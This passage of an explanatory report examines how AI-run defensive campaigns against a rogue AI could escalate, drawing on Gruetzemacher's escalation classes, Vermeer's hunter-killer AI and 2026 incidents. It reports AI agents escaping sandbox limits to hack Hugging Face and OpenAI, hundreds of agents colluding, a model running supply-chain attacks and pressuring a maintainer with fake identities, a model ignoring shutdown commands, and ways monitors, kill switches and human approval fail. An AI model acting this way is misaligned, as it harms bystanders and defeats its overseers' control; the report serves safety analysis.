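# How a defensive campaign by AI against a rogue AI can escalate and cause collateral damage

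## What a defensive campaign against a rogue AI would involve

A defensive campaign against a rogue AI is a sustained effort to contain and remove an AI system that has escaped human control. Unlike ordinary computer security, which protects one owner's machines, a campaign would follow the system into networks, data centers and devices that belong to other people, and it might cut connections or power that those people also depend on. No one has yet reported such a campaign, so most of the literature consists of proposals and arguments. The nearest real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

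A loss of control would set off such a campaign. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, reserves the term for cases where at least one general-purpose AI system runs "outside of anyone's control" and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for responding to such events, adopts this definition because it restricts the term to catastrophes. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, uses a wider definition that covers AI systems operating outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended, however hard or easy recovery may be. It calls the system responsible a rogue AI. The July 2026 incident fits Vermeer's definition but hardly fits the narrower one, since OpenAI could end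 it by stopping its own test runs.

Collateral damage is harm that a defensive measure does to people, machines or services that are not its target. Escalation is a rise in the scale, severity or scope of a conflict as each side responds to the other. Gruetzemacher uses "escalatory measures" to mean a ladder of steps that the defender plans in advance, an idea he takes from the nuclear strategists of the 1960s. A planned ladder can still lead to escalation in the ordinary sense, because a capable opponent may respond to each step.

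### Why defenders would turn to AI

The Hugging Face intrusion gives some idea of the speed defenders would face. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the intruding agents between July 9 and July 13, an average of two to three a minute. The few that mattered were scattered among thousands of failed attempts, and the company's staff found it impractical to reconstruct the sequence by hand. They gave the logs to AI models and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

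A rogue AI would also be software, so it could run as many copies at once. Gruetzemacher describes a possible swarm of self-replicating agents across cloud servers, home computers and other devices. Each agent might be unsophisticated, but removing one would leave the rest, which could copy themselves again while the defenders worked. No single administrator would have access to all the machines involved. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that even in the July incident, which was far smaller, OpenAI's models got into four accounts on four separate public services.

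These difficulties are the case for defensive AI, meaning an AI system that people deploy to find, block or remove a rogue AI. Hugging Face's log analysis is a modest real-world example that used the company's own data. A hunter-killer AI would go much further by entering the systems a rogue AI occupies and removing it there, but it exists only as a proposal.

### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher names five things an advanced AI system needs to run, which he calls "survival dependencies": data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production facilities and power. He orders them roughly by the harm that shutting them down would do. Containment means taking away enough of these to stop the system from spreading or acting, without necessarily destroying it. He sorts the measures into three classes by how severe an incident would have to be to justify them.

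| Class | What the incident justifies | Measures against a rogue AI | Measures after an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local action, up to a single data center | Closer monitoring, isolation of the affected system, countermeasure AI | Automatic kill switches, sealed test environments, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions on critical infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power, coordinated international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network segmentation, emergency controls on computing |
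| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of cross-border infrastructure |

The last two columns differ because a rogue AI works against the defenders, while in an accidental loss of control no system does. In an accident, for example, several AI systems may be reacting to one another too fast for anyone to intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, meaning automatic interruptions that are prepared in advance and that people can quickly reset. Because a rogue AI adapts to the defenders' actions, he wants officials to authorize each step against it deliberately and keep that step in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

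The steps between the classes are uneven. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to require closing just two or three data centers. If closing one is not enough, the system has probably already spread widely or many agents are acting together, and the response would have to be much larger. Class 1 measures also assume that the rogue AI runs on infrastructure the authorities can find and control, which may not be true. If it has moved onto consumer devices, defenders may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, which he considers the main source of concern about collateral damage.

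In his view, defenders should move up to the next class of measures when the incident's damage reaches the same order of magnitude as the damage those measures would cause. That threshold is very high for Class 2, because a rapid shutdown of power would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. He would reserve Class 2 for cases where humanity is about to be disempowered, and would require very strong verification and authorization at the highest political level. He concedes that such verification may not be available quickly.

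The framework is less consistent about where defensive AI belongs. Its ladder puts "countermeasure AI" in Class 0, beside monitoring and isolation, but a footnote assigns Vermeer's AI tools to Class 1. A program that watches one data center fits in Class 0, but one that spreads through other people's computers has a reach closer to that of a network shutdown.

### Containment before neutralization

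Gruetzemacher divides the response into two stages, containment and neutralization. Containment comes first because it limits the damage soonest. Neutralization then removes the threat so that people can safely lift the containment measures. If they lift them earlier, he argues, they return to roughly where they were before containment. The rogue AI may still be running in confinement, or dormant copies may remain on machines that will start again once power or connections return.

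Gruetzemacher illustrates this with a thought experiment. Before its defeat, a rogue AI splits up its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hides the pieces on many consumer devices. It also leaves behind a small program that monitors news and communications for signs that governments are relaxing their emergency measures. When the program detects such signs, it reassembles the model, which now starts with knowledge of how its first attempt failed. Gruetzemacher grants that running a model across such devices might require too much computation and be very slow. The thought experiment does not establish how likely such a return is.

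The longer neutralization takes, the longer hospitals, shops and factories go without whatever the defenders have switched off, and the more collateral damage accumulates. One certain remedy would be to leave some measures in place indefinitely, or to replace the affected computers and networks outright, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do either unless the damage has already come near an existential scale. He allows that rebuilding could begin with the rogue AI contained but not neutralized, though it would be harder and perhaps incomplete.

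### Measures of global reach

Vermeer considers an extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and the continuity of government. He examines only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. Three meet these conditions: nuclear detonations in space, whose electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground; a shutdown of the global Internet; and AI tools, including hunter-killer AI. He leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, so his results do not show whether those would work.

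He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. Each depends on several assumptions all being true, and he judges these hard to satisfy even for a government willing to accept heavy collateral damage. He thinks the AI tools are more likely to work than the other two, but they are also the most speculative and could create new dangers. He therefore recommends that governments plan and coordinate with one another before a crisis, so that quick regional and national responses are possible, and that they put prevention first. His paper is a preliminary feasibility analysis and is not based on any trial or simulation.

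Vermeer and Gruetzemacher differ on the order in which to use these tools. In a layered strategy that Vermeer sketches, AI tools attack the rogue AI first, and an Internet shutdown then limits its further spread. Gruetzemacher would cut infrastructure first, because hunter-killer AI cannot sever an opponent's power or connections quickly enough, and then use the hunter-killer AI to neutralize the opponent. His order gains time, but a hunter-killer AI that travels through networks would have trouble reaching its targets once defenders had cut those networks. Neither author resolves this problem. The two papers are not wholly independent, because Gruetzemacher was a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper.

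### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The tests used many agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to have no internet access obtained it and looked for answers to test problems they could not solve. Some of them searched for answers inside Hugging Face. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month.

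The actions that Hugging Face recovered run from July 9 to 13, and OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11 to 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis limited to the week of July 7 to 13. According to METR's August 2026 account, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

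Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of July 13, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts, and disclosed it on July 16. Its staff closed the points of entry, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. They also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base. They first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but this failed because the models' safety guardrails did not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked much of the work. Forlini identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers.

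None of this stopped the agents at their source. From July 13 to July 19 they attacked OpenAI's internal networks, until a security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to begin halting the test runs. Hugging Face had known for days that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not know whose system it was. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

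The response was costly, though neither company gave a figure. OpenAI quarantined the research model, paused part of its training of new models and moved staff to security work. On August 26 it was still holding back its largest planned training run, and it acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Hugging Face's teams worked around the clock, and the company advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which left a small part of the work to outsiders.

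Hugging Face used AI to notice the intrusion and to read the logs afterwards, but the published accounts describe no defensive AI that pursued the agents or fought them for control of a machine. The incident was therefore not an AI-versus-AI campaign, and it would fall in Class 0 of Gruetzemacher's scheme. His example of that class, published two months earlier, is an AI agent that causes damage from inside a data center until its developer detects it, terminates it and tightens the conditions for later tests.

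Events at OpenAI shortly before the intrusion bear more directly on the order of containment and neutralization. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI took the affected internal service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. It resumed testing on July 7, and by July 8 agents had found new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. These agents came from a model that had trained while the earlier message board was in use, and the managers in charge of the response had not grasped the board's significance. Although the agents were not dormant copies of the kind Gruetzemacher imagines, OpenAI had lifted its containment while the cause of the trouble remained.

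### How a defense can go wrong

- The defensive AI may itself escape control, because the independence it needs to defeat a rogue AI also makes it hard to restrain.
- Attack and response may follow one another faster than people can make decisions.
- Countermeasures may break bystanders' machines and the essential services that run on them.
- Disconnecting networks may disable payments, public safety and traffic control while leaving the rogue AI other routes.
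- Shutting down data centers and power may do as much harm as the attack.
- Defenders may hit the wrong target if attribution fails, that is, if they misjudge who or what caused the attack, and other states may take the response for an attack on themselves.

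## Defensive AI that itself escapes control

A hunter-killer AI would have much the same skills as the system it hunts, and the people who release it could lose control of it too. Vermeer gives three minimum requirements for such a system. It needs the offensive skill to enter computers, stay on them and run its own programs there. It must be able to disrupt, contain or remove a rogue AI that adapts and has substantial computing resources. And it must stay under human control or be "effectively aligned with humans", so that it does what people want even when nobody restrains it. Vermeer takes the offensive skill for granted, since defenders would consider such a weapon only if a rogue AI already had that skill. He worries that a system able to beat a rogue AI may be impossible to keep under human control.

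Later tests support his assumption about offensive skill. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had OpenAI models attack a hardened simulation of a company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached their target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had only automated protection, and no human or AI security team responded to the intrusion. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The runs are good evidence of offensive skill but little evidence that the models could beat an opponent that fights back.

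### Why capability and control may conflict

Vermeer puts the conflict in a few sentences. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. To remove a rogue AI from machines it holds, the defender has to enter unfamiliar systems and answer moves that its operators did not foresee.
2. Restrictions on the defender, whether rules written in advance or a person's approval of each step, make it slower or more predictable.
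3. The rogue AI works under no such restrictions and can exploit the difference well enough to survive.
4. People cannot reliably control a system that picks its own targets and methods in unfamiliar conditions.

If all four hold, a defender that can win has to act largely on its own, and people cannot count on being able to stop it.

If the rogue AI has spread across many owners' machines, it is hard to dispute that the defender must enter unfamiliar systems. If it is still inside one developer's data center, the staff can isolate or switch off the servers and don't need a hunter-killer AI.

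Restrictions weaken a defender, some far more than others. A limit on how many machines it may enter in an hour slows it down constantly. A ban on entering hospital networks has no effect until the rogue AI moves into one, but a rogue AI that learned of the ban would have a reason to do so. Vermeer considers pairing the hunter-killer AI with a guardrail AI, a separate system that keeps it within bounds, but suspects that the guardrails might leave the hunter-killer AI unable to compete.

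The premise about control is the most open to doubt. Vermeer's wording allows for a defender whose aims match its operators', and such a system could be fully independent without danger. But it is hard to know beforehand that a system has such aims. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before letting a limited group use the model again. Defenders who released a hunter-killer AI in an emergency would have little time for such a trial.

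The argument supports the claim that each increase in a defender's independence makes control over it less certain, though it does not prove that capability and control exclude each other. That is still enough to make the choice between them hard in any incident serious enough to call for a hunter-killer AI.

### Whether computing power can make up for restraint

Vermeer offers a reply to his own worry. A rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power from scattered devices, against resistance, while the defender could use whole data centers. That advantage might outweigh the defender's restrictions, if an AI system's capability really depends on how much computing power it has.

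Having more computing helps the defenders to some extent. AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing. But the quality of the model also matters. In the test on the simulated company network, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to do what GPT-6.2 Astra did in about a third of the time and for less than half the money. A rogue AI built on a better model could offset much of the defenders' advantage in hardware. A rogue AI might also well obtain a few hundred dollars' worth of computing, and for tasks of that size the defenders' data centers may add little.

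The reply is stronger where controlling the AI takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them. Defenders with whole data centers could easily supply that. But extra hardware does not shorten the time a person takes to approve a step. Defenders would more likely use it to run many copies of the hunter-killer AI, and each copy is another agent that may go out of control.

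### The case for narrow tools

Another way to reduce this risk is to limit what the defensive AI does. Vermeer defines AI tools as narrow models whose freedom to pursue goals on their own has been removed or restricted. His hunter-killer AI is hard to fit within this definition because it would have to spread by itself and outwit an adaptive opponent.

A British pilot used defensive AI in a narrower role. According to Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, government teams spent a month using advanced models to search the code of nine public organizations for weaknesses, without launching simulated attacks on networks. The UK government notes that its published code has already passed extensive scrutiny, which made it easier to hand to outside models. An agent in this role can report a flaw and leave the repair to people.

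Against a rogue AI, narrow tools like these could search logs for its traces, find the weaknesses it might use next and list the machines that people should disconnect. They may be enough while the machines' owners cooperate and the rogue AI moves slowly, but they would not remove it from thousands of machines whose owners nobody can reach. Narrow tools therefore avoid the conflict between capability and control mainly in milder incidents, where defenders least need a hunter-killer AI.

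### The defender exceeds its authorized scope

An out-of-scope action is one that an AI agent takes outside the targets or task its operator authorized. A hunter-killer AI could take such an action while still pursuing the goal its operator gave it, for example by breaking into a bystander's server to reach the rogue AI faster.

AISI discovered this kind of behavior by accident. Its *Incident Report*, disclosed in August 2026, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous hacking work. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the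 other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It tried to put malicious code into software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack), and it used invented identities to pressure a real maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

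The agents did all this to complete their task. AISI had misconfigured some of the prompts, so that agents wrongly believed the challenge had no solution within its intended bounds. It suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. The misconfigured prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents exceeded their scope even with correct instructions. OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Operators of a hunter-killer AI would find such a boundary much harder to draw, since they could not list every machine in advance. Their agents would also have a very difficult task by design.

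In September 2026 AISI published a deliberate test of the same behavior, this time in a simulation without internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the testers had supplied a summary of earlier failed attempts, and Astra justified its actions by claiming that the attack was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it.

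Operators can also get the boundary wrong. Anthropic reports four incidents in which its Claude models reached real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. A defensive AI given an inaccurate list of the rogue AI's machines could attack bystanders' machines while following its orders exactly.

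### What tests without safeguards show

All these tests ran without the filters that companies put on their public models, so they do not measure how an ordinary customer's AI system behaves. The lack of filters makes the test conditions closer to those of a hunter-killer AI. Its job would be to break into computers, so its operators would have to loosen or remove the cyber classifiers designed to block this. Operators could still keep other safeguards, such as live monitoring and network restrictions, which AISI did not have in place in July.

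The rates measured in one test carry over poorly to other settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own testing, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. AISI's September test ranked the two models in the opposite order. The tests set different tasks and counted different things, and a change of setting was enough to reverse which model looked safer. OpenAI also describes Astra as better at staying within its authorized scope, which may be true in many settings even though it wasn't in AISI's test.

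AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September results. A model that recognizes a simulation might attack more freely because it expects no one to be harmed, or more cautiously because it suspects that someone is watching. The July runs show that such behavior is possible on the real internet, although AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real. It seems to be rare elsewhere. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no incident as serious as the four it already knew of.

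Together, the tests show that current models sometimes exceed their authorized scope to finish a hard task, even after clear instructions. They do not measure how often a future defensive AI would do the same.

### A fleet of defenders

Even a low rate matters when many copies work at once. If each run goes out of scope independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs does so is

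1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

At AISI's 6.3% rate of out-of-scope runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fleet of 50 runs has about a 96% chance of at least one going out of scope (1 − 0.937^50), assuming the runs are independent. On average, about three would. Eleven runs are enough to bring the chance of at least one above 50%. At Astra's rate of 29.2%, ten runs bring it to about 97%.

The formula also implies that to keep the chance of any out-of-scope run below 1% in a fleet of 1,000, no more than about 1 run in 100,000 could go out of scope on average. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need roughly 300,000 runs without a failure, and those runs would have to resemble the real campaign.

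However, the copies would probably not fail independently, because they would share a model, instructions and perhaps a mistake in those instructions. Suppose that one campaign in ten begins with a faulty instruction that gives each run a 63% chance of going out of scope, and that no run does so in the other nine. The average rate is still 6.3%, but the chance of any failure in a fleet of 50 falls from 96% to about 10%. When the instruction is faulty, about 32 of the 50 agents go out of scope together. Such a fleet would look safe in most campaigns, but operators might be unable to contain a failure of that size.

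Contact between agents can raise the risk instead. In the July runs, one AISI agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The rate for agents that work alone would then understate the rate for a fleet. Agents may also divide up the work so that one of them always meets the obstacle that may lead it to exceed its scope, which would make a failure somewhere in the fleet more likely than the formula predicts. The 96% figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly small risks add up.

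### The rogue AI deceives or takes over the defender

An attacker can also turn a defensive AI against the people it protects. Language models read instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an attacker can hide commands in material that the model has to read, a technique called prompt injection. "Friendly Fire," a brief from the research institute AI Now, demonstrates this attack on defensive agents. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf had agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI check the security of untrusted code, and instructions hidden in the material led the agents to execute malicious commands on the user's computer despite the existing safety measures.

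A hunter-killer AI would be more exposed to manipulation than the agents in this demonstration. It would have to read files, logs and messages on machines that the rogue AI controls, and the rogue AI could have written any of them. By contrast, the code in the British pilot came from the government's own organizations. In AISI's July runs, an AI agent did try to plant malicious instructions where it reasoned that automated systems might pick them up and carry them out.

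AI Now considers the weakness inherent in the design of today's language models. It advises against letting any agent that takes in untrusted data run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. That advice would rule out a hunter-killer AI, whose job requires both untrusted data and that kind of access. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed or whether anyone will find a remedy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that may not be enough against an opponent that can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would be about 95%.

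A defender taken over in this way could do more damage than one that merely strays. The rogue AI would gain the defender's access to other people's systems and perhaps the use of its data centers, the advantage that Vermeer's reply depends on. Even without a takeover, a rogue AI might cause harm by deceiving the defender. It could plant false traces that send the defender after bystanders, or forge a message that appears to grant the defender wider authority.

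### The defender shares the rogue AI's flaws

Defenders in a hurry would probably use the strongest model available, and the rogue AI might be a copy or close relative of that model. The defender could then have the same training fault that led the rogue AI to escape. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 agents that were supposed to work separately joined in one attack, so a defender could conceivably cooperate with the AI it was sent to remove. No one has reported a defensive AI doing this.

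US government guidance already accounts for the risk that related models share the same failure. In October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten practices for incidents in which AI agents break their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices are voluntary and deal with model training and evaluation. Investigators should have people verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from outside the family that caused the incident, according to a National Law Review summary. They should also look for the same failure in similar agents, and operators should pause those agents.

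In a campaign, this would mean building the defender from a different family of models than the rogue AI's. That protects against faults peculiar to one developer's training, but it has two drawbacks. The best model outside the rogue AI's family may be weaker, and the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors on AISI's simulated network shows how much a single generation can matter. Different families also share flaws, so using a different one reduces the risk of a shared failure but doesn't remove it. AI Now's demonstration worked on agents from two companies, and models from the same two companies exceeded their scope in AISI's July runs.

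### The defender keeps running or keeps its access

If the campaign succeeds, someone then has to switch off the defensive AI, and it may not comply. Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* describes a controlled 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model ignored explicit commands to shut itself down.

A more ordinary problem is that an agent's access can outlast the agent. In AISI's runs, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the earlier run still had an effect after it ended. A hunter-killer AI would leave far more behind, because the offensive skills Vermeer says it needs include the ability to establish a lasting presence on each system it enters. Criminals or a surviving copy of the rogue AI could use any of these footholds that the defenders failed to remove.

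It may also be unclear when the campaign is over. If pieces of a rogue AI could lie dormant on consumer devices, as in Gruetzemacher's thought experiment, there would always be a reason to keep the defender running for another month. Emergency powers could then become permanent without anyone deciding that they should.

Vermeer also proposes self-spreading programs that would starve a rogue AI of computing power. He calls an embedded kill switch for these programs ideal but possibly optional, because defenders might care more about stopping the rogue AI than about recovery afterwards, and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. The same reasoning applies to a hunter-killer AI, since a stop mechanism strong enough to protect the public from it would also be a target for the rogue AI.

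### Narrow permissions and authority that expires

The simplest limit on a defensive AI is to restrict its access. The NIST, NSA and CISA practices recommend the least access that a task requires, infrastructure that is discarded after one use, and a list of permitted network destinations that agents can reach only through a monitored gateway. They also recommend mapping and restricting every means by which an agent could keep its access or relaunch itself. These measures suit a defender that searches its owner's logs, but they conflict with a hunter-killer AI, which has to reach unlisted destinations and stay on the machines it enters. Operators could still confine each agent to one network and require new authorization before it moves to the next.

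Such grants could also expire. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that, because advance testing has limits, control should rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and recurrent authorization. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of its Mythos model, but the most worrying behavior appeared only later, during monitored use. Under recurrent authorization, a defender would lose its access after a fixed time unless people renewed it. People would have to act to continue the access rather than to end it, so it would lapse even if no one declared the campaign over.

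When a defensive AI's access expires, it loses only the access that operators granted. Expiry does not close accounts that the AI created for itself or remove programs that it left on other machines. A fixed deadline could also stop the defensive AI before it finishes removing the rogue AI, which would give the rogue AI time to recover.

### Human approval for irreversible acts

Operators could let the defender observe and isolate systems on its own but require a person's consent before it deletes data, disables a machine or enters another owner's network. AISI's September test exposed a weakness in this arrangement. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment. The model sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

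The remedy is to have the harness, rather than the model, determine whether a person has approved an action. The harness is the software that connects an agent's model to files, accounts and tools, and it can block a destructive command until a named person gives valid approval. Silence or an ambiguous answer then counts as a refusal. But the harness cannot ensure that the person judges well. AI Now warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's proposals, and of "prompt fatigue" among people who face many requests under time pressure. If a fleet of agents sends hundreds of requests an hour, approval is likely to become a formality. Human approval can work as a limit only if operators reserve it for a few irreversible acts.

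### Stand-down drills

Operators can also practice ending a campaign. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes stand-down drills, in which an organization orders an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost its access to systems and is doing nothing further. The agent's reply does not matter if it can still use its tools. The drill has to include all the agents that will work together, because testing agents individually can miss what they can do as a group.

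A drill would be good at finding leftover accounts and forgotten permissions, which are easy to look for once an agent should have none. It would be less reliable at catching a system that recognizes the exercise and complies only while it lasts. It also cannot reproduce a rogue AI that is trying to keep the stop order from arriving. A realistic drill for a hunter-killer AI would need a simulated opponent, spread over many machines, that attacks the stop mechanism.

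### Control Room

OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November 2026, is the most developed shutdown system any AI company has described. It grew out of a failure in September, when a research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* recounts that a monitor detected the behavior and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The Next Web (2026) had reported earlier that month that responders were to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

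Control Room determines from outside a research job whether the job can continue. Each job receives an identifier, and before the model generates any output, the software that runs it checks with a central service whether the job still has permission. Once someone revokes the permission, the model stops producing output for that job. According to OpenAI, further progress becomes impossible at most 35 seconds after the stop order. The delay occurs because the system stores permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests.

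Those 35 seconds begin only when the order arrives. At the two to three actions a minute that Hugging Face recorded in July, a model could take one or two more actions in that time, whereas it could have taken 300 or more during the delay in September. How much time Control Room could save therefore depends mostly on how quickly a monitor or a person decides to use it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying process may continue after the model has stopped. Control Room also does not reverse anything the model has already done, such as sending a message or installing a program on someone else's computer. OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on false alarms.

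Where the model runs determines whether a similar system could restrain a hunter-killer AI. A model that copies itself onto the machines it enters no longer needs permission from the central service. Operators can cut off a model that stays in the defenders' data centers and sends out only commands. This design fits well with Vermeer's reply, because the model uses the defenders' computing power and stays where they can stop it. But it needs working network connections, which an Internet shutdown would break.

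The central service also becomes a weak point in a conflict. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that when Control Room fails, through a fault or an attack, it blocks all requests to the models until it works again. That rule is sensible for research, where a halt only delays the work. In a campaign, however, a rogue AI could stop every defender at once by disabling the service. If operators removed the rule, they would risk a defender continuing to act when nobody can reach it.

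### Stopping and restarting a defender

The NIST, NSA and CISA practices give the most detail on what to do after agents are stopped. Operators should automatically shut down the affected runs, revoke the credentials the agents accessed, rebuild compromised systems, and close hidden channels and other ways back in. Before a restart, they should rebuild the agent from verified copies, confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Leadership should then record its decision and the risk it accepts.

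The practices define a control incident by "uninstructed" actions, and they count an action that results from prompt injection as instructed. If a rogue AI used prompt injection to take over a defensive AI, the defender's actions might therefore fall outside the definition, although the public would face the same danger. Anyone who adapted the practices to a defensive campaign would need to cover both uninstructed actions and those that result from prompt injection.

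Timing is a harder problem, because a company can pause a training run for weeks to do these checks, but pausing a defender in the middle of a campaign leaves the rogue AI unopposed. If all the defenders come from one model family, operators who follow the advice to pause similar agents would have to pause all of them at once. They could follow the advice and still continue the campaign if they had a reserve from another family that they had already tested and drilled.

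A replay tests the controls only against a known path, and OpenAI's agents found new paths within a day of the July 7 restart. Operators who restart a defender after an out-of-scope action would do better to give it narrower permissions than before and widen them only as it proves reliable, even though this gives the rogue AI more time.

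## Exchanges that outrun human decisions

In a defensive campaign, each side would react to the other's moves. If both sides act automatically, the exchange could grow far beyond what anyone authorized by the time an official reads the first report. There is no real exchange of this kind to study, so the evidence comes from a simple mathematical model, a stock-market crash, simulated crises and the history of hacking between states.

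### The action-reaction loop

The loop begins when a defensive AI detects suspicious activity and blocks it. Security agents can already connect signals from different systems and begin containment almost in real time, according to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026). Older monitoring software compares data with fixed rules, but these agents can, without a new instruction from a person, extend their search from one suspicious machine to the users, machines and processes connected with it.

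The rogue AI then responds by finding another route, copying itself elsewhere, or attacking the defender. OpenAI's agents found other routes after the July 7 restart, but they were working around an obstacle, not retaliating.

A takedown could also cause a rogue AI to spread. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that plans and carries out hacking operations on its own. It would divide its model into pieces and store each piece on several machines. If defenders shut down some of them, the others would reroute their traffic and plant new copies. Dubber and Lazar concede that slow connections between distant machines would limit its performance, and they know of no public evidence that anyone has deployed such an agent.

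When the threat returns, the defending AI's operators may give it more permissions or more targets, or the AI may exceed its authorization. It might go from blocking one server to disabling a data center, and then to entering a neighboring company's network. The rogue AI then faces a broader attack, and the cycle repeats.

Escalation in this loop can mean more actions, more severe actions or more places affected, and these do not always occur together. A defender that blocks a thousand connections an hour on its owner's network may harm nobody else. But a limit on the number of actions would still allow a single command that could endanger a town by stopping a water pump.

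### Richardson's model

In the 1930s the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote a pair of equations to describe arms races. They can also describe a defensive AI and a rogue AI that react to each other:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* *y* − *m* *x* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *b* *x* − *n* *y* + *h*

- *x* is the defender's level of activity, such as its blocks and strikes per minute, and *y* is the rogue AI's level of activity.
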